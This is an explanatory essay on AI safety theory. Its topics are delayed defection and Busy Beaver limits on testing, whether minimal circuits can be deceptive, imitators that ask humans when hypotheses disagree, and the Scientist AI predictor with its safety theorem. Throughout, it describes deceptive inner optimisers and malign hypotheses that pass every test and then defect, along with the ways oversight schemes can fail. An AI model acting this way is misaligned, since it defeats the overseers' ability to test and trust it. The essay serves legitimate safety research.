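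No computable function can stay above BB(L). Suppose some computable function f did. To find out whether a given calculation ever finishes, we could write a program of length L that performs the calculation, prints a 1 after each step, and prints a 0 if the calculation finishes. If the program prints more than f(L) 1s, the calculation will never finish. We would then have a general method for deciding whether any calculation finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

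One might hope that the average case is better. There are 2^L strings of L bits, so there are at most 2^L programs of length L. Suppose the slowest program takes BB(L) steps to reveal itself and all the others are easy cases that take no time at all. The average wait is then at least

BB(L) / 2^L.

If a computable function stayed above this average, multiplying it by 2^L would give a computable function that stayed above BB(L), which is impossible. Dividing by the number of programs therefore makes almost no difference to how fast the wait grows.

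A single program accounts for that entire average, so a tester who picked a program at random would almost always get an easy case. But training doesn't pick programs at random, which makes this less reassuring. It discards programs that fail, which removes the easy cases that print an early 0 but keeps the slowest program, because that one passes every test until the disaster.

Limiting the time per output doesn't help. The program in the proof above performs only one step of its calculation between outputs, so it always answers quickly, yet its 0 may come after any number of 1s. A limit on the total running time would rule out a very late 0, but only by stopping the program.

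According to the argument, someone who only watches a program's outputs must wait for at least BB(L) of them to be certain that it is safe. Demski and Garrabrant accept that a program's shortness gives some confidence. Someone who could read the code, or who needed only a high probability of safety, would not have to wait that long.

### The smallest circuit for a task

A program can delay its defection because it can store how far it has got, but a Boolean circuit has no such memory. It consists of simple gates, such as one that outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, and its wires form no loops, so each gate works once for each input to the circuit. A circuit can still contain an adversary, but the adversary can defect only in response to something in the circuit's input.

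In *Open question* (2018), Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could be a daemon, the older name for an inner optimiser with its own aims. For example, the smallest circuit that predicts a person's behaviour to some level of accuracy might be an agent that predicts well only because good predictors survive. He blamed the daemons in Solomonoff induction on too much computing power, and suspected that none would arise if designers selected only for efficiency.

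Christiano argued informally that a daemon does unnecessary work. If it uses complicated reasoning to decide whether to predict well, and always concludes that it should, a smaller circuit could skip the reasoning and start from the answer "yes". That circuit could not decide otherwise later. He made the same point by arguing that a daemon that solves the problem must contain the computation that solves it, and that this computation is a smaller circuit on its own.

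He credited Taylor with exploring this second version. In *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?*, she imagined an agent that wants to send a rocket to Neptune. It can think about rockets, or simulate an alien civilisation and ask for a design. The aliens may have good reasons to supply a rocket that reaches Neptune, but they might also fill it with robots that serve their own ends. An agent that could extract the aliens' knowledge of rockets would not need the aliens. Taylor concluded that daemons should not be a problem for idealised agents, and followed this with a post titled *Maximally efficient agents will probably have an anti-daemon immune system*. A commenter on that post thought it more likely that a well-constructed mind would never develop sophisticated daemons, and pointed out that the brain's visual system does not seem to attempt a takeover.

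The intuition is hard to prove. The concepts of daemon and optimisation are vague, and Christiano expected to sharpen them only while solving the problem. A daemon's useful calculations may also be impossible to separate from its scheming. In the extreme case, the daemon is encrypted, meaning that no efficient procedure can find the smaller circuit from the larger one. A proof would then have to show that a smaller circuit exists without giving an efficient way to construct it.

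One commenter proposed a counterexample in which the adversary comes from the problem itself. We train a circuit to predict an opponent's moves in a series of games. The opponent knows that the later games will be different, so during training it imitates another agent, chosen to mislead us later. The smallest circuit that predicts the training games contains that agent. This is a real danger, but it doesn't clearly answer Christiano's question, because any accurate predictor of those games would have to represent the agent.

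*Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* conjectures that if a set of tasks does not require deception, the most efficient program that reaches a given level of performance is not deceptive. It states this conjecture for several measures of efficiency: the average or maximum number of steps, the total number of gates, and the depth of a circuit, which is its longest chain of gates. These measures can favour different designs. For example, adding eight numbers takes seven additions whether they are added one after another or in pairs, but adding them in pairs shortens the longest chain from seven additions to three. A proof for one measure might therefore not carry over to another.

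### Hubinger's argument that small circuits can deceive

Evan Hubinger worked on Christiano's question at OpenAI, with Christiano's guidance. In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), he began by explaining why a speed penalty looked promising. The simplest program for a hard task may well be a deceptive optimiser, but it spends extra time checking whether training is over.

He then argued that a speed penalty can still produce deception under two assumptions. The first is that there is a set of tasks for which the smallest circuit solves each task by learning, meaning that it searches for a good policy and then runs it. The second is that this search finds a deceptive policy for at least one of those tasks.

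Suppose every task is to classify pictures, given some labelled examples. The examples aren't fixed in advance, so the smallest circuit that does these tasks may contain a general learning method. That method might search for simple classifiers because doing so takes fewer gates, and on one of the tasks the simplest classifier that fits the examples might be deceptive.

To turn the set of tasks into a single task, Hubinger joined them together. The combined task starts by choosing one of the original tasks at random, and nothing the system does can move it from one to another. If there are N tasks and J_i(π) is the expected reward of policy π on task i, the expected reward on the combined task is

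J(π) = (J₁(π) + J₂(π) + … + J_N(π)) / N.

A circuit therefore reaches a given score on the combined task exactly when it reaches that average over the original tasks, so the smallest circuit that does so is the same in both cases. By assumption, this circuit runs a deceptive policy on at least one original task, so it is also deceptive on the combined task.

The fastest way to search for a model need not find the fastest model. The penalty on computation applies to the outer circuit, but the circuit's own search may have no such penalty. Hubinger called this the problem of "forwarding the guarantee". A measure that also favoured circuits that search only among small circuits might avoid the counterexample, but he left open whether such a measure exists.

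The logic is simple, so the result depends almost entirely on its assumptions. One commenter noticed that the proof uses no property specific to deception, so any other property of a policy could replace it. The proof also does not use the fact that the circuit searches. It proves that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks is deceptive on one of them, then there is a single task whose smallest circuit is deceptive. The converse is trivial, because a single task is also a set of tasks. The commenter concluded that the result shows that two open problems are equivalent. Hubinger agreed that the proof was more general than he had presented it, but answered that the story about learning gives a reason to believe the proof's assumptions.

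Another commenter objected that if efficiency removes unnecessary reasoning about whether to behave well, it should also remove an unnecessary search and keep only the result. People use machine learning because they cannot write a good image classifier directly, but one written directly would be faster than one that first had to learn. For a fixed set of tasks, a circuit could identify the task and then apply the best policy for it.

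Hubinger had partly anticipated this. A circuit that stores an answer for each task grows with the number of tasks, while a learning method stays roughly the same size. If each stored answer takes 1,000 gates and the learner takes a million, the learner is smaller once there are more than 1,000 tasks. He also gave the example of finding the lowest point of any convex (bowl-shaped) function. There are so many such functions that he would be surprised if anything beat gradient descent, which moves downhill. The commenter accepted that a table of answers would not work there, but still expected the fastest solution to be a combination of very good heuristics.

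Both views could be right about different tasks. Hubinger's example makes it plausible that some small circuits have to search, but the search is gradient descent on a bowl-shaped surface, which leaves no room for deception. His argument requires a search over a set of policies that includes deceptive ones, and nobody has shown a task where the smallest circuit runs such a search.

Christiano later called the argument a reasonably convincing negative answer to his question, but asked whether the search for small circuits was to blame. The deception in Hubinger's example comes from an inner search, which runs inside the circuit and favours simple models. If selection for small circuits were safe in itself, designers might get the inner search to use the same precaution. Christiano imagined a model that trains a second model and passes on its forecast. People who cannot check the forecast have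 to judge it by how the second model was trained. If they understand why a penalty on computation makes a search safer, they will prefer forecasts from a model trained with that penalty, and their preference will push the first model towards safer searches. He was unsure whether this could work at every level.

*Distillation of "How Likely is Deceptive Alignment?"* summarises a later argument by Hubinger that deceptive models are slower than aligned ones but also simpler. Selecting models for low computation would therefore favour the aligned ones, but the resulting systems would probably not perform well enough to compete. Christiano had conceded a related point in 2018, writing that his question mattered little in itself because almost all realistic learning procedures strongly favour simple models.

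### Networks without weight sharing

One source of that preference for simplicity is weight sharing, where a network uses the same weights in many places. A convolutional network, for example, applies the same small filter to every part of an image. Taylor reports a remark by Christiano that neural networks without weight sharing are probably benign. Each computational step in such a network has its own weights that training must set correctly, which severely penalises additional computation.

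In the Game of Life, every cell follows the same rule at every step, so a network with shared weights can learn the rule once and apply it everywhere. Taylor notes that a large enough convolutional network could simulate the Game of Life and would then have the same problem as Solomonoff induction. Without shared weights, a network simulating a million cells for a million steps would have to learn the rule separately in 10¹² places, so a civilisation could hardly evolve inside it.

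This is a plausible reason to expect no simulated civilisations in such networks, but it does not exclude smaller adversaries that need less computation. It also applies to few of the systems people want to use. The Sokoban network, the clearest case of a learned planner, runs the same layers several times before each move and so depends on reusing its weights. Taylor suggested looking for a version of the argument that covers networks with some weight sharing.

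## Predicting only where the hypotheses agree

Another approach lets malign hypotheses keep their weight but prevents any one of them from determining a prediction alone. The predictor answers only when all its leading hypotheses agree. Otherwise it asks a person or gives no answer.

In the earlier example with two hypotheses, the malign one was 1,024 times as probable as the true one, and they disagreed about the decisive bit. An ordinary inductor would follow the malign hypothesis. A predictor that requires agreement among all hypotheses with at least 1/2,000 of the weight would give no answer, because the true hypothesis has 1/1,025 of the weight.

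Asking for help matters most when a single mistake could be irreparable. As *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) points out, most online learning algorithms essentially try every behaviour and see what works, which makes sense only if no catastrophe is possible.

### An imitator that asks

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, worked out this approach for an imitator, a program that learns to act as a particular person would. They call that person the demonstrator. Nothing in their setting ever restarts, so a mistake can have permanent effects, and the imitator goes on learning while it is in use. It has a set of models of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight, and does the following at every step:

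1. It updates the models' weights on the demonstrator's past actions. Actions that the imitator chose for itself don't count.
2. It ranks the models by weight. A model belongs to the top set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it. The designers choose the small number α.
3. For each available action, it finds the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives to that action, and it takes the action with that probability.
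4. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

The probability of asking is therefore

θ = 1 − Σ min π(a),

where the sum runs over the actions a and the minimum is over the models π in the top set. If the models agree completely, θ is zero. If two of them are certain of different actions, θ is 1.

### One decision with three hypotheses

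Suppose an imitator is standing in for a bank clerk when a suspicious payment request arrives. The imitator has three models of the clerk, and α is 0.05.

| | Weight | Approve | Refuse | Refer to a manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Malign model** | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| **True model** | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| **Cautious model** | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| **Imitator acting alone** | | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

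The top set includes the true model, because 0.28 is more than 0.05 × 0.98, but not the cautious model, because 0.02 is less than 0.05 × 1. The last row gives the lower of the two remaining models' probabilities for each action. These add up to 0.20, so the imitator asks the clerk with 80 per cent probability.

An inductor that averaged the three models would approve the payment with a probability of about 66 per cent. The imitator has a 10 per cent probability of approving it without asking. If it asks, the clerk approves the payment 10 per cent of the time, which adds 8 points and brings the total to 18 per cent. This is still more than the clerk's own 10 per cent, because the malign model has lowered the probability of refusing. While the true model is in the top set, however, the total probability of any action is at most 1 + θ times the demonstrator's own probability of taking it, so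 a single step can at most double it.

If the clerk answers "refuse", the malign model's weight falls from 70 to 14 per cent. A second refusal in a similar case would reduce the weight to about 1 per cent, and the model would drop out of the top set.

### What the theorems guarantee

The theorems assume that the true model of the demonstrator is in the imitator's set, with some prior weight w. The most important result for safety is that the true model stays in the top set forever with a probability of at least

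1 − α/w.

If the true model starts with weight w = 1/1,000 and α is 1/100,000, the probability that it always stays in the top set is at least 99 per cent. It can leave only if its weight falls to α, which means that the inverse of its weight reaches 1/α. That inverse starts at 1/w and on average never rises, so the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α/w, or 1 per cent.

The designers therefore have to set α well below w without knowing w. A commenter considered ten billion models with equal weight and an α of 1/10,000. The top set would then contain 10,000 of them, and the true model would be included only by luck.

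A second theorem limits the questions. If |A| is the number of available actions, the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

|A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12).

The imitator may never stop asking questions, but it must ask them less and less often. When the true model stays in the top set, a similar bound limits how much the imitator's action probabilities can differ from the demonstrator's.

Two further results compare whole courses of events. They also require the environment to be "fair", meaning that an action has the same effects whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose it. Under this assumption, an event that would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge remains unlikely with the imitator in charge, as long as the true model stays in the top set. Vanessa Kosoy noted that the imitator choosing an action and the demonstrator choosing it are not physically identical events,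 and that an attacker might exploit the difference.

With two actions and the values of w and α above, the bound on a single step falls below 1 only for events so unlikely that their probability has more than a million zeros after the decimal point. The simple doubling argument gives a much better bound, and the theorem improves on it only for sequences of roughly 10²⁰ steps or more. Cohen admitted that his bounds were loose. He was 75 per cent confident that his method of proof, not the algorithm, prevented a tighter limit on the risk of catastrophe.

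A small experiment supports him. Cohen and colleagues simulated a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, with 531,441 possible models of her choices. A client left once the evidence was 100 to 1 that the recommendations followed the wrong pattern. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked roughly 487 questions per run, and no client left. The agent had to recommend a restaurant at about three-eighths of the steps, and the imitator asked at roughly 4 per cent of those. If all the models began with equal weight, the theorem would have allowed a total of about 2 × 10⁵⁰. However, none of the models behaved well for a time and then defected, so the experiment provides little evidence about malign hypotheses.

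The paper also proves a version for pure prediction, which is closer to benign induction. The bound is stronger, with squares in place of cubes, because a predictor sees every outcome while the imitator learns only from the answers to its questions. But when a predictor abstains, someone else has to supply the answer, and nobody can say whether a dam that was never built would have failed. Imitation avoids this problem because a clerk can always say what they would do with a payment.

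### The price in questions

The same trade-off appears in "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning, which Li, Littman and Walsh introduced in 2008. A KWIK learner must either predict accurately or say "I don't know", which it may do only a limited number of times. With 1,024 deterministic hypotheses, one of which is true, a learner that follows the majority makes at most 10 mistakes, because each mistake eliminates at least half the remaining hypotheses. A learner that waits for unanimity makes no mistakes, but may have to say "I don't know" 1,023 times, since each answer it then sees might eliminate only one hypothesis. In the comments on *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, one participant proposed learning a teacher's goals mainly from the times when the true and malign hypotheses agree about the teacher's behaviour. Another recognised the similarity to KWIK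 learning and thought the approach decent if learning the teacher's instrumental goals was enough.

Cohen posted his paper on the AI Alignment Forum as *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021), and Paul Christiano asked how many questions the imitator would need to ask. He imagined N hypotheses about a person, one of them true, and N decisions that could each be catastrophic. On one decision, all the false hypotheses recommend the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, a single false hypothesis warns against the right action. The imitator cannot tell these cases apart, so it has to ask every time. The number of questions therefore grows in proportion to 1/w, and Christiano thought w was probably below 2 to the power of minus 10¹⁴.

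Cohen agreed about the worst case but thought it unrealistic. At first, most false models would fail at ordinary prediction, so each answer would eliminate many of them. That would leave only the competent malign models, and the number of questions would depend on their weight relative to the true model's. He also expected many of these models to defect at the same especially valuable moments, so one answer would eliminate all those that defected together.

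Christiano replied that a competent agent would avoid moments when others were likely to trigger a question. Cohen pointed out that spreading out helps malign models as a group, by exhausting people's patience, but does not benefit the one that defects first. Evan Hubinger thought they might coordinate anyway. Cohen answered that they cannot interact and each would do better by letting others make the sacrifice.

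The imitator asks people for help whenever a leading model departs far enough from the rest, so as long as they keep answering, this dispute is about how much work safety requires of them. The danger is that they get tired of answering and raise α, which could remove the true model from the top set.

Kosoy sketched a cheaper method for predicting a single bit, again with deterministic hypotheses. It assumes that the true hypothesis has a prior weight of at least δ, and that all malign hypotheses together have at most ε. The predictor discards every hypothesis with a weight below δ. It outputs whichever bit leads by more than ε, because the malign hypotheses are too light to have reversed the result. It also outputs any bit that all remaining hypotheses predict, and otherwise it asks. While the total remaining weight is far above ε, it asks only when the two sides are almost tied, so each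 answer removes about half the weight. Later, each answer removes at least one hypothesis. The number of questions is therefore roughly

log₂(1/ε) + ε/δ.

If ε is 1/100 and δ is 1/10,000, this comes to about 107. Christiano accepted the result for people who behave deterministically. For people who act partly at random, a malign hypothesis can shift probabilities slightly without making an obviously false prediction, so he expected the second term to become (ε/δ)², which is 10,000 in this example.

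### A gap of 30 bits

Christiano's warning to Kosoy about methods that act only when confident also applies here. If malign hypotheses have 99.9999999 per cent of the probability, the odds against the true one are 999,999,999 to 1, or about 29.9 bits. The number of questions becomes impractical at around 30 bits, though there is no sharp threshold.

| Malign hypotheses' lead | True hypothesis's share | Kosoy's ε/δ | Cohen and colleagues' bound |
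|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | About 1 in 1,000 | 1,024 | 5 × 10²² |
| 30 bits | About 1 in a billion | 1.1 billion | 6 × 10⁴⁶ |
| 100 bits | About 1 in 10³⁰ | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 10¹³¹ |

The last column assumes two actions and an α of one-thousandth of the true model's weight. Kosoy's figures are the more useful guide to how many questions are needed, because Cohen and colleagues' bound is so loose. At one question per second, 1.1 billion questions would take about 34 years.

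Cohen and colleagues suggest starting with a run of questions to increase the true model's weight. This works well if many false models disagree with the true model early on, but it doesn't work well against malign models that agree with the true model until disagreeing is more advantageous.

In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano thought there was a significant chance that the ratio ε/δ was 2¹⁰⁰ or more. He argued that a difference of 100 bits would be unsurprising if the models are a trillion bits long. Cohen guessed that the honest model was shorter, because a treacherous one has to work out the truth and also decide when to depart from it. Christiano answered that part of a program can take more code to specify than the whole program. For example, a short program might generate a long model of a person and then run it, and writing down that model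 directly would take more bits.

He added that if Cohen was right, the method would be unnecessary, since one could just use the simplest model. Cohen agreed, and said he worked on the problem in case he was wrong. The method is therefore most useful if malign hypotheses are ahead by only a few bits.

Cohen also observed that a malign model with a thousand times the true model's weight is no harder to eliminate than one with little weight, since a single answer can rule out either. Christiano replied that a lead of 100 bits allows about 2¹⁰⁰ malign models, because one can always add bits to a short program. Meaningless bits would not increase the number of questions, since the copies would all defect together, but bits that specify different times to defect could.

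### Whether training keeps many hypotheses

Hubinger first objected that the paper avoided the problem by treating the trained model as a perfect Bayesian reasoner. Rohin Shah corrected him, explaining that the Bayesian updating represents the training process, which selects among models that may themselves be optimisers. Hubinger withdrew the objection and became much more interested in the work, but he still doubted that practical training resembles Bayesian updating. Training a neural network is more like finding the single most probable model than keeping a large population of them, so there are no other models to compare its predictions with.

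Christiano shared this concern. He expected efficient systems to run one hypothesis most of the time, so comparing many could multiply the computation needed for every prediction by ε/δ. Kosoy suggested training several networks from different random starting points, or training a second network to give the opposite prediction and seeing how much harder that was. Hubinger replied that networks from the same training process tend to behave alike, and there is evidence that larger networks are even more alike.

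The most serious obstacle in practice seems to be that all the hypotheses can agree and still be wrong. Suppose engineers train five networks in mazes where every door is red, and all five learn to head for red things. They will agree about a red window, so nobody will be asked for help. The theorems assume that the true model is in the top set, and adding more networks does not ensure that.

Asking people can also fail if all the systems do it at once. Christiano wondered whether all the aligned systems in the world might stop and wait for people at the same moment. Kosoy would begin with a single AI project to work out how to organise the rest.

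### Later versions of the idea

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) applies a similar rule to k generative models. Its algorithm draws an output from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give it, divided by the average of all k probabilities. After R failed attempts, the algorithm abstains. If three models give a text probabilities of 0.30, 0.02 and 0.01, and s is 2, the averages are 0.015 and 0.11, so the algorithm accepts the text about 14 per cent of the times it is drawn. If s is 1, the probability that an attempt returns a particular output equals the lowest probability that any model gives it, as in Cohen and colleagues' imitator.

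This algorithm gives every model the same weight, so simplicity gives a malign model no advantage. The designers must supply enough safe models, which is difficult if they all come from similar training. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) describes a variant that abstains less often but sometimes returns answers on which the models disagreed. When every attempt fails, it tosses a coin to decide whether to abstain or return one of the rejected outputs that came closest to acceptance.

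Other researchers have studied when a system should ask. In robot-learning experiments, *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) found that fixed thresholds on uncertainty led robots to ask too rarely when safety was at risk. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of agents built on language models, describes a rule that the system should defer when its own expected loss exceeds the expert's plus a penalty for asking. This rule is sensible for unintentional errors, but a malign hypothesis with most of the weight could make the system's estimate of its own loss too low.

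*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) extends the approach from imitation to an agent that maximises reward. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a large loss, −L. The agent hands control to a trusted mentor whenever the value it predicts falls to −1 or below. If L is 99 and the agent otherwise expects a reward of 1 at every step, it hands over control once it assigns a 2 per cent chance to permanent loss. It also follows mentors at random times to learn from them, but does so less and less often. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor almost all the time.

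They also prove that the reward-maximising part of the agent never triggers a sufficiently simple kind of event before a mentor has. One possible reason this holds even if a malign hypothesis has most of the weight is that the universal prior also contains longer versions of that hypothesis, which make the same predictions until some new event occurs and then predict −L. If the event takes 10 bits to describe, such a version has about a thousandth of the original's weight. If L is 99, it lowers the predicted value by only about 0.1, but if L is 9,999, it lowers the value by almost 10, and the mentor takes over. The protection is weaker against harm that takes many bits to describe, because the corresponding versions have much less weight.

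## Predictors proposed as safer AI systems

Ebtekar and Cohen's agent pursues rewards and hands control to a mentor when it expects trouble. Other researchers would rather build powerful AI systems that pursue no goals and only predict or explain, leaving decisions to people or separate software. Their plan applies the restriction to induction in practice, with large neural networks in place of the ideal inductor.

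The most developed plan is for "Scientist AI", a system that explains the world from observations without acting in it. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) because they feared that current training methods, which teach AI to imitate people and reward it for results, could give AI agents goals such as self-preservation. Yoshua Bengio, the lead author, founded the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. In September 2026 the Canadian and German governments backed the work with 300 million Canadian dollars, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*.

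### Theories and answers

A Scientist AI has two main parts. The world model generates theories that could explain the observations and gives each a weight. The inference machine estimates the probability that a given answer to a question is right. It does this by averaging the theories' predictions according to their weights, as an inductor does with its hypotheses.

Each theory's weight depends on how well it fits the data and on a prior that, like Solomonoff's, favours short descriptions. The theories are causal models written in natural or formal language, but the ideal that Bengio and colleagues want to approximate is close to the universal inductor.

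In the short term, they planned to adapt an existing language model to produce explanations and estimate the risks of other systems' actions. In the longer term, they want to train a new system from scratch, partly on synthetic examples from the world model, so that it does not inherit habits from imitation or reward. The training objective would have a single best solution, the correct probabilities given the prior and the data. They expect more computing power to make the system safer by bringing it closer to that solution.

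*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) developed the design further. Before training, software would convert every text into a record of who claimed what, and when. The system would learn, for example, that the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards, but would treat whether the claim is true as a separate unknown. A component called the Explainer would have to consider whether a claim is true whenever it explains why somebody made it.

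The predictor is meant to explain people without imitating them. A model that continues a liar's text may learn to lie, but one that explains the text can treat the lie as a fact about its author. The paper sets requirements for the conversion but gives no finished algorithm and reports no experiments.

### Why the designers expect no goals

In the 2025 Scientist AI proposal, dangerous agency combines intelligence, goals and the ability to affect the world. A Scientist AI would have the intelligence but no goals, and could affect the world only through the probabilities it reports.

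Bengio and colleagues count a system as having a goal if it prefers one outcome to another without evidence favouring that outcome. A chess program prefers winning. An image classifier that learns to give accurate probabilities has no such preference, but it acquires one if its designers count mistakes about cats twice as heavily as mistakes about dogs.

To keep the predictor from acquiring goals, the 2026 design requires "consequence-invariant" training, which never rewards, penalises or selects a predictor for what happens when people use its answers. If a forecast of a medicine shortage makes people hoard the medicine and so causes the shortage, the predictor gets no credit for being right. The rule also applies when developers choose between saved versions of the predictor. A company that kept whichever version its customers liked best would break it, and commercial pressure could make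 that hard to avoid.

Designers can use the observed consequences of a predictor's predictions as ordinary data when they train a later predictor. This seems reasonable, since a predictor that never learned from events after its release would soon be out of date, but it means that predictions stay separate from training data only within each training run.

### What training may produce inside the predictor

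Training a network only to predict does not restrict what it does internally. Trained predictors can run gradient descent on examples in their input, and language models can plan a rhyme. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues accept that an inner optimiser might give coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. Their main theorem concerns how likely training is to produce a predictor that behaves this way, whatever the cause.

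The theorem assumes a guardrail, which withholds any answer that the predictor expects to raise the risk of a specified harm too much. A predictor is dangerous if using it behind this guardrail still increases that risk by more than a set amount, compared with never answering. Predictors with similar scores on the training objective form a band. Let R be the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band when the networks have random initial weights, and let C be the largest factor by which training increases the fraction within a band. Then

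probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

If R is one in a trillion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a billion. If C is a trillion, the bound is 1 and gives no protection. The proof applies the two limits to each band and adds up the results.

The case for a small R is that serious harm often requires many coordinated errors. The paper's example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users, with 100 wrong safety judgements for each. If each error had an independent probability of 1 per cent, all 10,000 would occur with a probability of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. This calculation only illustrates the scale, and the theorem does not assume independence. In practice, one misconception, such as the belief that flattery never harms anyone, could cause every error. An inner optimiser with a single harmful goal could also coordinate them.

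C may be small because training does not directly reward harm. But training could still favour an inner optimiser because optimisation helps it to predict, and the optimiser's goal could then cause harm elsewhere. Whether this makes C large depends on how often random networks with equally good scores would contain such optimisers. Sampling random networks to find out is impractical because almost none would predict well. The paper acknowledges that neither C nor R can be computed directly in practice. Finding many dangerous predictors in one band would refute a claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it.

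LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes its central result as an argument that the chance of a dangerous system is extremely small "under clearly stated conditions". The theorem proves a bound on this chance, but the claim that the bound is small rests on informal reasoning. Support for other parts of the safety case also varies.

| Claim in the 2026 paper | Support |
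|---|---|
| The ideal posterior favours no outcome over another that is interchangeable with it | Theorem |
| The probability of a dangerous predictor is at most C × R | Theorem, if C is finite |
| C × R is small | Argument |
| The trained predictor approaches the posterior on the questions people ask | Assumption |
| The posterior's answers are safe behind the guardrail | Assumption |
| The predictor understands factual statements as people intend them | Argument, with suggested tests |

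The result about overconfidence depends on the assumption in the fourth row, that the predictor approaches the posterior on the questions people ask. Given that assumption, the share of those questions on which the predictor is overconfident provably approaches zero. Overconfidence here means, for example, being more than 95 per cent sure of something to which the posterior gives less than 90 per cent. Even a small share could include the one question on which a disaster depends. The argument for a small R helps little here, because it concerns harms that a single mistaken answer is unlikely to cause.

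### Agents inside the theories

Bengio and colleagues also argue more simply, without using C or R, that as computing power grows, the predictor approaches the posterior, so its guarded answers become as safe as the posterior's. Christiano's argument about malign hypotheses challenges the assumption that the posterior is safe. Michael Cohen, who debated that argument with him, co-wrote both Scientist AI papers.

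The 2026 paper gives two replies to the worry that a theory containing a malicious agent might dominate. People could detect the theory by asking the predictor for its explanations. The posterior would also predict the harm the agent was going to cause, so the guardrail would withhold more answers.

Both replies work well against a theory that openly describes someone who intends harm, but they are less convincing against the hypotheses Xu described, which contain only the laws and starting state of a universe. An explanation listing those laws could look innocent. The universe's inhabitants would also control what the hypothesis predicts about harm, so they could make it predict none, and the guardrail would then release the answer.

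The proposal requires theories to use the same causal mechanisms for the future as for the past. This would exclude a theory with a built-in instruction to start lying in 2030. It does not obviously exclude a theory whose inhabitants decide to lie in 2030, since their decision would follow from laws that never change.

### Forecasts that steer events

A predictor without goals can still influence what it predicts. The 2025 proposal suggests asking what would happen if the Scientist AI did not exist or had no effect on the world. This removes any benefit from a self-fulfilling forecast, but the answer may be wrong once people hear it. In the earlier example of a newspaper and a bank, suppose the chance of a run would be 20 per cent without a forecast. Publishing that figure would reduce the chance to about 16 per cent.

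In the 2026 design, the predictor instead estimates the effect of publishing each possible forecast. Separate software, called the scaffold, looks for self-fulfilling forecasts, which in the bank example are 10, 60 and 90 per cent. The scaffold would choose between them using explicit rules that people can inspect, such as preferring the lowest risk of harm. Choosing 10 per cent is sensible, but it is a decision about what should happen, so the system as a whole steers the outcome even though the predictor does not favour any outcome.

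Bengio and colleagues use a random walk to show how training might stop the predictor from steering by itself. A number starts at 0 and moves one step left or right at a time. The predictor publishes the probability that the next step will be to the right. Any forecast between 1/4 and 3/4 becomes the true probability and is therefore accurate. A predictor could keep the number near 5 by publishing 3/4 whenever the number is below 5 and 1/4 whenever it is above.

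Left and right are interchangeable at the start, so a consequence-invariant predictor must treat them alike. If q(z) is its forecast at position z, then

q(−z) = 1 − q(z).

The predictor that steers towards 5 breaks the rule because it publishes 3/4 at both 3 and −3. But one that steers towards 0 satisfies the rule, because it publishes 1/4 at 3 and 3/4 at −3. A predictor that drives positive numbers towards 5 and negative numbers towards −5 can also satisfy the rule.

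The rule therefore prevents steering only between outcomes that are interchangeable given the past and the prior. Its protection depends on how many such symmetries exist, which the paper calls a critical caveat but does not analyse. An AI system's continued use and its shutdown are probably not interchangeable, so the rule may give little protection where people most want it. The rule also applies to the training process, and an imperfectly trained predictor may still break it.

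### Language models as predictors

Scientist AI follows earlier attempts to get safe help from prediction. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Evan Hubinger and other researchers, treats language models as predictors that people can direct by describing a situation. For example, someone might give a model the opening of a paper in which a careful scientist solves a problem and let it predict the rest, instead of asking it to solve the problem directly.

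Using a predictor as a safer AI system can fail if the model is a deceptive agent that only appears to predict. It can also fail with a model that only predicts, because the predicted text may be unsafe. The risk grows when people ask for more impressive text, since such text is usually less likely to exist, and the model must predict what sort of world would contain it.

For illustration, suppose a model thinks that there is a 1 per cent chance that a malign superintelligence wrote a given scientific paper and a 99 per cent chance that people did. People produce a solution this good once in 10,000 papers, and the superintelligence once in ten. Given that the paper contains such a solution, the probability that the superintelligence wrote it is

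(0.01 × 0.1) / (0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.91.

An accurate prediction would then probably imitate a malign author. This can happen without a deceptive inner optimiser, so better training would not remove the problem.

The method could still be worth using. If researchers have only a small chance of solving a problem, using a model to predict what they would write after solving it may work much better than waiting for them to succeed. *Conditioning Predictive Models* limits this advantage mainly to cases where the model assigns a probability well below 50 per cent to a malign superintelligence already existing.

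Scientist AI reduces the problem by separating whether a claim is true from who makes it. Users would ask it whether a proposed design works, instead of what a brilliant engineer would write about the design. They would still need a source of designs, and if a language model supplied them, they could come from the same malign author. The main protection would then be the predictor's assessment of the designs.

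The two proposals treat the influence of predictions differently. When Scientist AI makes a forecast, it accounts for the effect of publishing that forecast. A language model that predicts a fictional paper has no comparable step, so its output could persuade readers to do something that nobody asked it to predict.

### From forecasts to actions

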